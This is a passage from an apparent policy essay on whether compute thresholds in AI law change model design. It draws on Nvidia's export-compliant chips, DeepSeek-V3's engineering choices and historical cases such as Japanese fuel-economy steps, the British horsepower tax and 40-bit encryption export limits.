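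European law may have led developers to withhold the best-known models missing from the EU, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold probably did not. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, denies the multimodal versions to people and companies based in the EU, but Meta had released the much larger Llama 3.1 405B there two months earlier. Meta's dispute with European regulators over the use of personal data for training is a better explanation. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large also excludes the EU, but with 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens, that model took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, far below the threshold.

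Release dates offer a sharper test, because the AI Act gave companies two extra years to comply for models on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If OpenAI had considered the duties a heavy burden, it would have had good reason to release the model a week earlier. But the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so OpenAI may have seen little risk in missing the date.

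Some companies did not comply. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These summaries are among the lighter duties that begin around 10^23 FLOP. Ignoring a duty until the regulator writes is cheaper than redesigning a model to escape it, and as long as companies can do that, a threshold has little influence on design. Understating compute would also be cheaper than a redesign, but it is riskier now that employees can report violations through the whistleblower tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

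A company near a threshold might also stop publishing its training compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* reported in 2024 that most well-known commercial models did not disclose it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training. But secrecy began before the thresholds. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, seven months before Biden's order, citing competition and safety. Competitors can learn a good deal from the figure. The industry paper in the German lobby register calls it potentially "highly sensitive information" but accepts that the AI Office should receive it.

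The thresholds may have made small developers more open. *EngGPT2* and *Thomson* publish their compute totals and compare them with the EU threshold, and *Thomson* uses the Commission's method of calculation. A company benefits from showing that its model is below the threshold but has no such reason to publish a total just above it. Public records would therefore show many confirmed models under 10^25 and few just over it even if nobody had changed a training run, and a researcher could mistake this selective disclosure for bunching below the threshold.

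The AI Office is better placed to tell the difference. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers must notify it within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that they will. The guidelines expect them to foresee this when they allocate compute for a run, so some companies will send a notification before training is complete. If one of them then withdrew its notification and released a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the AI Office would have a record of both the planned run and the smaller actual one.

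## What limits on AI chips did to chips and models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These rules are the closest thing to an experiment in how engineers respond when a government limits compute. Because the rules limit supply, the choices of Chinese laboratories show the effects of scarcity rather than of a reporting duty. The response of Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, is more relevant to thresholds, because it faced a published numerical limit and could design a product to fit it.

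### Chips built to fit the rules

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to ship a chip to China only if the chip reached two limits at once. One was a data exchange rate with other chips of 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The other was an arithmetic performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second is exactly at that limit. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement worked as a ban for most customers.

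The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one figure. Its A100 scored 4,992 on arithmetic and exchanged 600 gigabytes a second. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Nvidia was selling a substitute in China, the A800, with the exchange rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said customers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable" to reach 600.

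Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, exchanged 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 and was slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI training hardly uses. Its AI arithmetic performance stayed at 15,832, more than three times the limit. Fortune (2023) described both modified chips as tailor-made for the Chinese market. Slower links probably hurt customers less than slower AI arithmetic would have, because good software can hide some of the time chips spend exchanging data, but nothing makes up for missing arithmetic.

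A year later the bureau concluded that chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the limit on links, which, as the Georgetown research centre CSET points out, was the figure Nvidia had designed around. The new rule kept the arithmetic score, renamed "total processing performance", and added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not simply combine more small chips. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence at a score of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density was 5.92 or more. A second tier, which required advance notice to the bureau, began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

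Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. That speed gives it a score of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts its density at 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) that Nvidia had samples ready about three weeks after the bureau announced the new limits.

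| Chip | Arithmetic score | Exchange with other chips (gigabytes a second) | What Nvidia cut | Limits it had to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | | |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Links | Under 600 for links (2022) |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | | |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Links and 64-bit arithmetic | Under 600 for links (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Arithmetic | Score under 2,400 and density under 3.2 (2023) |

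The density limit favoured a large chip with almost half of its processing blocks switched off. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, but only 78 of its 144 processing blocks are active. Regulators calculate density by dividing a chip's score by its whole area, so inactive blocks lower the density. A chip with the H20's score and less than 740 square millimetres of silicon would have fallen into the second tier. Reusing an existing design also saved Nvidia time and money.

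Nvidia restored the fast links on the H20 because the rule no longer measured them. It also gave the chip 96 gigabytes of fast memory, which the rule had never measured. Memory speed matters most in inference, because a chip must read a model's active parameters from memory for each new token and does little arithmetic with them. Patel and colleagues found the H20 over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models, though it had only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic score. The bureau had measured what limited training, so its rule allowed a chip that was good at inference. Laws that count training compute also leave out inference.

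These chips are the clearest case in the debate of a product built to meet a regulatory number. Nvidia could design to the limit because it sets a chip's speed before making it, and the 2022 rule used the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure. A developer planning a training run cannot be as certain how much computation the law will count. Nvidia also had about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter, according to Lee, and could save much of it by modifying an existing chip. By contrast, developers just above 10^25 FLOP can keep their model and pay for evaluations and paperwork.

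The H20 could be exported to China without a licence until April 2025, when the Commerce Department required one by private letter. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion. Sales resumed that July, and in January 2026 the department began to consider exports of the much stronger H200 case by case, as the National Law Review recounts. Chinese regulators also banned imports of the H20 to promote domestic chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP. The chip shortage that Chinese developers faced in these years therefore varied from month to month, and American policy was only one of its causes.

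### From slower links to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, eight to a machine. Inside a machine, chips exchange data over NVLink, the connection Nvidia had slowed for China. Between machines, they use a slower network called InfiniBand.

V3 uses both heavily. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and each token goes to eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens constantly travel between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the ratio of calculation to communication as roughly one to one. The main training run took 54 days, and could have taken about twice as long if the chips had waited for every exchange to finish before calculating again.

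DeepSeek reduced the traffic between machines by limiting each token's eight experts to at most four machines. The software sends one copy of the token over InfiniBand to each of those machines, and NVLink passes it to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case traffic between machines, from eight copies of each token to four.

DeepSeek carried out most of the remaining data transfers between chips at the same time as calculation. Its DualPipe method feeds small batches of text into both ends of a chain of chips, which work on one batch while the data for another is travelling. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks, about 15 percent, to manage communication, which left fewer for calculation.

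DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale. It also regularly moved running totals into more precise storage. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

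In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues explain which of these choices they made because of the hardware. They state that Nvidia had slowed the H800's links "for regulatory compliance", and that they therefore avoided tensor parallelism during training. This method splits a single multiplication across several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer, and the slow links made that inefficient. The engineers also report that their network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints", which they do not name, kept the number just above 2,000.

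DeepSeek's explanation of the routing limit is less conclusive. It says the limit makes good use of the H800's links because NVLink on that chip is about four times as fast as one InfiniBand connection. But the American rule had slowed NVLink, and the bottleneck was InfiniBand. On an unmodified H100 the ratio would have been about nine to one, making it even more attractive to send one copy of the data to each machine and distribute it inside. DeepSeek might well have limited routing on the better chip too. It had already used a similar restriction in its previous model, V2, although it also trained that model on H800s.

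The other techniques have broader justifications. The technical report states that DualPipe improves efficiency even without heavy communication. Zhao and colleagues justify 8-bit arithmetic by its lower cost, memory use and traffic. The export rule had not reduced the H800's 8-bit speed.

| Choice in DeepSeek-V3 | Main reason DeepSeek gives | Effect on training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Slow links inside each machine | None |
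| At most four machines per token | Unequal speed of links inside and between machines | None |
| Communication during calculation | Heavy traffic between experts | None |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Cost, memory and traffic | None |
| Mixture of experts | Lower cost of training | Lowers it |

Four of these five choices would not help a developer stay under a compute threshold, because they let a small number of chips finish sooner without reducing the number of operations. A chip shortage and a limit on FLOP therefore call for different engineering. Only the mixture of experts helps with both, and it has the weakest link to the export rules.

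### Whether scarcity caused the design

Others draw a bolder conclusion than DeepSeek's engineers do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's use of export-compliant chips, along with compute-efficient models and better software, as an adjustment to American pressure. A January 2025 Brookings article, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to learn to use compute efficiently.

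Developers with plenty of chips also use these methods, which is evidence against scarcity having produced them. Google, which designs its own AI chips and has had plenty of them, published large mixture-of-experts models before the first export rule, and the DeepSeek-V3 report cites this work as its starting point. Nvidia had announced the H100, which supports 8-bit arithmetic, by the spring of 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) compared the best data-centre chips of Nvidia, AMD and Intel and found that all three companies had extended their support to shorter numbers, mainly to meet demand from AI developers. IFP notes that leading AI laboratories commonly use 8-bit arithmetic even on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

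Chinese developers facing the same export rules still chose different designs. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of them. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training the Alibaba model takes 394 billion operations per token, compared with 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which has nine times as many parameters. Developers outside China also built both kinds of model. Meta, which had plenty of chips, chose to use every parameter in Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 2,448 billion operations per token to train.

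A handful of models is too few to show whether the chip limits changed how models were designed. Comparing many Chinese and American models of similar date and budget, from before and after October 2022, would give better evidence. The comparison would also have to end before developers could have copied designs from the other country, or else account for copying. Meta switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, four months after DeepSeek released V3. If the two countries' models converged after that, a researcher could not tell whether developers had copied each other or responded to the same causes.

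DeepSeek's history complicates the argument further. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100 chips before the controls began. On paper, that cluster could perform 16-bit arithmetic about one and a half times as fast as the H800 cluster that trained V3. High-Flyer had bought a version of the A100 with slower connections than those in Nvidia's own servers because it cost far less. Its engineers were therefore working around slow links to save money before the controls gave them a reason to. Zhao and colleagues describe V3's cost-effectiveness as a continuation of that earlier project.

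DeepSeek was short of chips despite its older stock. A100 chips lack the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used to train V3, and the company needed chips for experiments and for serving users as well as for training. Its engineers also wrote custom low-level instructions for the H800 to keep communication from interfering with calculation, laborious work that a company with ten times the chips might have skipped. The rules probably changed how DeepSeek divided the work among its chips, kept its cluster small, and made efficiency more valuable. Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic were available regardless of the rules, and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to adopt both.

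### The gap between Chinese and American models

If the controls hold Chinese developers back, their models should lag behind American ones. In 2026 they lagged by months. In May, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. According to the National Law Review, CAISI judged in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Also in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public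 closed models by about three months in early December.

These estimates partly measure the gap between open and closed models, because the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, further behind than its Chinese rival, although Amazon faces no export controls.

The gap in models also looks small beside the gap in chips. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, so a three-month lag corresponds to about a 1.8-fold difference in compute and an eight-month lag to a fivefold difference. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. National totals are a poor guide to single training runs, since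 American companies divide their chips among more laboratories and customers, but the difference between the two gaps is still large enough to need explaining.

Critics of the controls say Chinese companies closed the gap with American models because the chip shortage made them more efficient. But those companies could also distil American models, smuggle chips, rent them abroad, or use the ones they had bought legally. IFP, which supports the controls, stresses the legal purchases. Its paper *The H20 Problem* points out that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government stopped it, and argues that Chinese firms would have developed powerful models faster with full access to the best American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had been the chip bans and never money. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies trained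 on the H800 without significant problems, which suggests that the 2022 limits created less scarcity than the government intended.

The two sides contradict each other less than they appear to. A shortage can make a company more efficient and still leave it with a weaker model than it would have built with more chips. If Chinese models lag by six months, the controls may have set China back a year and efficiency gains then halved the delay. It is equally possible that the controls had almost no effect and Chinese companies were behind because they started late. Nobody can observe the models China would have built without the controls, so the lag alone can't settle which explanation is right. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also notes that the controls may slow the next Chinese model but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

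### Renting chips abroad

Chip rental weakens the argument from scarcity most, because for years a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one abroad. CSET pointed out this gap in 2023. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought large numbers of advanced chips, partly to serve Chinese customers, according to the law firm Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026).

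A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a foreign data centre if it gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. Sheppard calculates that 758 H100 chips exceed the limit. Just under the limit, 757 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would score about 32 million points, nearly three times the limit.

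The bureau had learned from the H800 and the H20. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips among several sites, because it counts "linked data centers" together, including those with only a digital connection. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if their use changes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote training of models for the restricted companies, even if someone else does the training. By Sheppard's reading, however, it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported.

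The bureau maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this rental. It had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside export law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to signs of a split within the government over the new rule. Whether or not the law allowed rental, companies acted as if it did.

For supporters of the controls, this means that the small gap in 2026 reflects a leaky limit, and that a tighter one would widen it. Those who credit scarcity with Chinese efficiency should expect a tighter limit to bring further savings in software and more investment in Chinese chips. But the rental market is a problem for their view too, because developers who could rent thousands of H100s were not as short of compute as the export rules implied, so their efficient designs need another explanation.

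The new rule could help show which of these accounts is right. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If many fail to get one, Chinese developers who rent chips will lose compute quickly, while those who own their chips will lose little. If scarcity drives design, the renters' models should then become noticeably more compute-efficient than the owners' models.

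## Rules that changed designs in other industries

Nvidia redesigned its chips for China within weeks of a new limit, but it is one company facing a rule close to a ban. Carmakers, software companies and navies have worked under numerical rules for much longer. In the best-documented cases, researchers know how many products changed and by how much. This evidence helps us judge when a numerical limit in a law is likely to change a technology.

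### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan has set fuel-economy targets for cars since 1979, and the targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the version in force for most of the 2000s, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at or just above that weight. A carmaker with a 1,500-kilogram model could therefore lower that model's target by 19 percent by adding 20 kilograms. Individual cars could miss their targets, because the government compared the average fuel economy of all the cars a company sold with the average of their targets. But lowering one model's target also lowered the average the company had to meet.

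In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) looked for this effect in government data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram bands and used the kind of bunching test that researchers could apply to training runs. They found 3.75 times as many versions at 1,520 kilograms as a smooth curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. They estimate that carmakers made about 10 percent of versions heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average.

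The weight estimate is conservative because it assumes that no car moved up by more than one step. The 10 percent is a share of versions, not sales, so a slow-selling van counts as much as a popular hatchback.

The best evidence that the rule caused the bunching comes from 2009, when the government introduced new targets with narrower steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. Buyers' tastes would not explain why the cluster at 1,520 kilograms shifted to 1,540 when the step did. That year the government also introduced a subsidy of about $1,000 for buyers of cars that met their individual targets, which may have contributed to the later clusters.

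Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the targets, and they are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee estimate roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars, assuming that the heavier versions made up a tenth of sales. A single target for all cars would not have rewarded weight. High (2018) reports in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* that a single target would have cost half as much as the weight-based system if carmakers that beat the target could sell credits to those that missed it. Without this trading, a single target would have cost more than the weight-based system.

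### Long-stroke engines in Britain

From 1921 British motorists paid an annual tax of £1 per horsepower, according to Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget*. The government did not measure the horsepower. It used a formula from the Royal Automobile Club, which Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, gives as

taxable horsepower = bore² × number of cylinders / 2.5

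The bore is the diameter of a cylinder in inches. The formula omits the stroke, which is the distance the piston travels. An engine's capacity equals π/4 × bore² × stroke × number of cylinders. Capacity per taxable horsepower is therefore about 1.96 × stroke, in cubic inches, so a designer who made the stroke a quarter longer got a quarter more capacity for the same tax.

The formula was accurate for older engines. It gives 22.5 horsepower for Ford's Model T, which actually produced 20 to 22, according to Simanaitis Says (2013), a motoring blog. It became less accurate as designers learned to get more power from the same bore.

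The MG TC, a sports car launched in 1945, shows how much tax a long stroke could save. According to Moss Motoring's *Stroke Me*, the car's engine had a bore of 66.5 millimetres and a stroke of 90. With four cylinders, that makes 1,250 cubic centimetres and 11 taxable horsepower. An engine of the same capacity with equal bore and stroke would need a bore of 73.6 millimetres and count as 13.4 taxable horsepower, so its owner would pay 22 percent more tax. At the contemporary rate of £1.25 per horsepower, the difference was about £3 a year.

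The engines that lowered drivers' tax were worse in some respects. According to Simanaitis Says, a narrow cylinder leaves less room for valves, and a long stroke adds friction and suits lower engine speeds, although such engines pulled well at low speed. The alternative engine's shorter stroke would have let it turn 22 percent faster at the same average piston speed.

Ford's cars are useful evidence because the company designed engines for countries with and without the British tax. Its American Model A had a bore of 3.875 inches, so it was taxed as a 24-horsepower car, and Mac's Motor City Garage's *A Ford For Britain* names the tax as one obstacle to its sales in Britain. In 1932 Ford introduced the 8-horsepower Model Y in Britain, with a bore of 56.6 millimetres and a stroke of 92.5. The bore was 61 percent of the stroke, compared with 94 percent in the Model T, and although a small car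 needs a small engine, it doesn't need one with such a narrow bore.

Nobody seems to have measured the tax's overall effect as precisely as Ito and Sallee measured the effect in Japan, and most of the evidence is testimony. *A Review of Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, an engineering survey written after the tax ended, says designers had been "almost forced" to use a small bore and a long stroke, and that they were now moving towards equal proportions. That change is limited evidence of the tax's effect, because strokes slightly longer than the bore were normal before 1921 and American manufacturers also introduced short-stroke engines in the late 1940s. The tax better explains why British engines' strokes became so long relative to the bore than why they were longer at all.

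The tax also protected British carmakers from larger American cars, but left them with models too small to compete abroad, according to Time's *Autos Shift into High*. The size of the effect on exports is unknown. When a member of parliament asked for figures in January 1945, the Chancellor replied that he was not aware that the relation between car taxes and exports "can be expressed in figures" (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1945). That October his successor told parliament that taxing cars by cylinder bore had no supporters (Hansard, 1945). In 1947 the government switched to taxing new cars by engine capacity, which gave designers no reason to prefer a long stroke, and a year later it switched to a flat £10 per car.

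### Weak encryption for export

Encryption software scrambles data with a secret number called a key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. In the early 1990s the United States controlled encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed government approval to export strong versions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an easier export route for software that used one of two approved methods with 40-bit keys. The software could exchange those keys by a separate method that used numbers of up to 512 bits. The council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

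A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996, a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every possible value in 15 days. The same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

Software companies built products to fit the limit. Netscape offered a boxed version of its web browser in North America with keys of up to 128 bits, and a 40-bit version online that people abroad could also download. Most American users had the online version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module, but the council expected that many would not.

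The limit also weakened the security of software sold in the United States, where it did not apply. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product required extra marketing, support and maintenance. The council concluded that the controls pushed large companies towards a "lowest common denominator" product that they could sell everywhere.

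The controls also affected how companies structured their software. The government restricted products that let customers plug in their own encryption, even if the products contained none. One company told the council that it was reluctant to build its software from separate modules, because even a hidden connection between them might prevent approval. Another removed all encryption from a product, including the functions for checking users' identities, which the rules exempted.

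These companies stayed well away from the limit because they could not predict the government's decisions. The council observed that clear rules have the opposite drawback, since companies tend to go "right up to the line" and look for ways to design around it. Counting products just inside a limit would therefore miss some designs that an unclear rule changed.

Some companies moved development abroad instead of weakening their encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015) that RSA Security hired foreign developers to write encryption software because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

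Netscape designed SSL, its protocol for secure web connections, to let a browser and a server agree on the strongest encryption method both supported. The options included the weak export methods. The government relaxed the export controls in 1996 and 1998, and in 1999 it announced that it would allow most exports with keys of any length after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Netscape then offered 128-bit browsers worldwide, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. But programmers left the weak options in server software to keep it working with old browsers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, traces the most common 512-bit number used for one of these options to a 2005 version of the Apache web server, released years after the government relaxed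 the rule that had made the option necessary.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone who controls the connection asks the server for an export-grade key on the browser's behalf. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the key. Green reports that breaking such a key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing, and that many servers kept the same key until they restarted. Scans by the University of Michigan (2015) found that 36.7 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade encryption. The share fell to 6.5 percent within about a week, mostly because a few companies that deliver web pages for thousands of others changed their settings.

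Two months later Adrian and colleagues published a related attack, Logjam, that worked on 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains. After a week of preparation, they could break a connection in about a minute. By 2016 only about 1 percent of servers still supported the option Logjam used, according to the security news site Threatpost.

Attackers could use FREAK and Logjam to force a connection down to export-grade encryption only because the export rule had led designers to include it. FREAK also depended on a programming error, and Logjam on a flaw in the protocol.

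### Cruisers, catalytic converters and French firms

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at eight inches. The negotiators chose those figures partly because Britain wanted to keep its newest cruisers, which were almost that large. Most existing cruisers were much smaller, but the major navies soon built ships close to the limit, because a smaller ship might meet a stronger opponent. Designers saved weight with thinner armour, lighter metals and welding. The treaty excluded fuel from tonnage, so a ship could carry more without counting as heavier. Some governments cheated, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a thousand tons. The size of the treaty's effect is uncertain, because the US Navy was already studying cruisers of about 10,000 tons before the conference.

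The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set a target that carmakers did not yet know how to meet. It required 1975 models to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models, and allowed fines of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rule. The government delayed the full requirement, but even the interim limits led manufacturers to fit most 1975 cars with catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Since lead ruins the catalyst, oil companies also had to supply unleaded petrol. Buyers gained little from cleaner exhaust from their own cars, so manufacturers probably would not have added converters so quickly without the law. But the law did not prescribe the converter, and Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine that did not need one.

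In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found fewer innovating firms just below that size. Firms just below 50 employees also increased their patenting less than other firms when demand grew in their export markets. Aghion and his coauthors use these patterns and an economic model to estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The response near 50 employees is direct evidence, but the national estimates depend on the model.

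The loss is confined to incremental patents. Aghion and colleagues explain that a company willing to cross the 50-employee threshold tries for a big advance, because a small one would leave it just above the threshold with all the new costs. If AI developers reasoned the same way, those that crossed 10^25 FLOP would go well past it, and a compute threshold would make some models larger.

### When a number changes a design

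The rules in these cases had an effect, but many rules do not. Ito and Sallee cite research on the Clean Air Act's exemption for small companies that found firms moved to less regulated counties but did not find that they stayed small to qualify. Aghion and colleagues note that thresholds often have no visible effect on the sizes of firms. They attribute the clear effect in France to strict enforcement by officials and strong unions.

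| Rule | Cost of being on the wrong side | Easiest way to change the measured quantity | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese fuel targets | Target up to 24 percent stricter | Add weight | Since 1979, with revisions |
| British horsepower tax | £1 a year per horsepower at first | Narrow the bore and lengthen the stroke | 1921 to 1946 for new cars |
| US encryption exports | Uncertain approval, or no export | Shorten the key | 40-bit route from about 1992 until the end of the decade |
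| Washington Naval Treaty | Breach of the treaty | Thinner armour, lighter materials | 1922 to 1936 |
| US Clean Air Act | Fines of up to $10,000 a car | None that was cheap | Since 1970, with delays |
| French labour rules | Equivalent to a 2.6 percent tax on profit | Hire fewer people | Decades |
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Evaluations, security, reports | Another company's teacher model, published synthetic data, longer reasoning | Duties since August 2025 |
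| State thresholds of 10^26 operations | Reports, and in Illinois audits | Distillation, longer reasoning | Since January 2026 in California |

To change behavior, a penalty must be large compared with the cost of avoiding it, but it can be small in absolute terms. Aghion and colleagues estimate a penalty of 2.6 percent of profit, which deters a firm with 49 employees from hiring another because one more worker adds little to its output. In Britain, £3 a year mattered because a longer engine stroke was a cheap way to save it. When avoidance is expensive, the penalty must be much larger, as it was under the Clean Air Act, and the result may be a new technology instead of a small adjustment.

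By this standard, the EU threshold is a strong incentive only for the few developers that want slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, and the American thresholds are even weaker incentives. The horsepower tax had a wider effect because it had no single threshold. Every increase in bore cost the owner more, so the tax influenced engines of all sizes. A tax on each unit of training compute would resemble it more closely than the present laws do, and would give even the largest developers a reason to use less compute.

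AI developers can lower the compute that thresholds count, but their methods generally have larger drawbacks than the carmakers' did. Training thresholds leave out inference, much as the British formula left out stroke, and the EU's count also omits the training of a teacher model. But a longer stroke added capacity at little cost, whereas longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. A Japanese carmaker could lower its target by adding weight without making the car less useful to its owner, while a developer that cuts training compute gets a weaker model unless it finds a substitute. Distillation is the closest equivalent to a longer stroke, because it can replace much of the lost training and most of its cost comes only once.

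The condition about markets is easier to meet. Ford designed a new engine for Britain because it wanted to keep selling cars there, and AI companies have similar reasons to stay in Europe and the largest American states. Unlike Ford, they can withhold one model from a region while still selling others there. If they don't, a regional threshold could have effects elsewhere, as the encryption rules did. A developer that trains one large model for the whole world can't cheaply train a second one for Europe, so if it stayed below 10^25 FLOP, customers everywhere would get the smaller model. It would also lose the larger model's value in every market, which makes it less likely to stay below the threshold.

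Enforcement is weaker for compute thresholds than in the historical cases because AI regulators still rely mainly on developers' own compute figures. By contrast, an official can weigh a car or count a company's employees. The US State Department tested exported encryption by sending data and a key to the company and checking the scrambled result.

The analogy is weakest on stability. British engineers designed engines around the same formula for 26 years. A Japanese carmaker could use the same weight step for several generations of a model because the weight of a typical car changes slowly. The EU threshold has been public for only three years, since December 2023. That is long enough to plan several AI models, which take far less time to develop than a car, but the models have changed a great deal in that time.

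Suppose a developer near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP wants to use four times as much compute each year, the rate at which compute for notable models has grown. In the first year it plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and by the earlier estimate it gains from stopping at the threshold if the duties would cost more than $0.3 million. A year later it plans a run of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at the same chip prices it gains from stopping at the threshold only if the duties would cost more than about $66 million. Within a year, the developer's strong incentive to stop at the threshold has almost disappeared, although the law has not changed.

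Better algorithms could slow this down by reducing the compute the developer needs, and so could a fixed budget or a shortage of chips. Publicly funded projects like Apertus might therefore stay near the threshold for years and have time to adapt their methods to it. For faster-growing companies, a threshold that rose with the size of the largest models would be more like the Japanese steps than a fixed one is, because the same developers would stay near it each year and have more reason to invest in methods that keep them below it.

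## How far a hard cap on compute could slow or redirect AI

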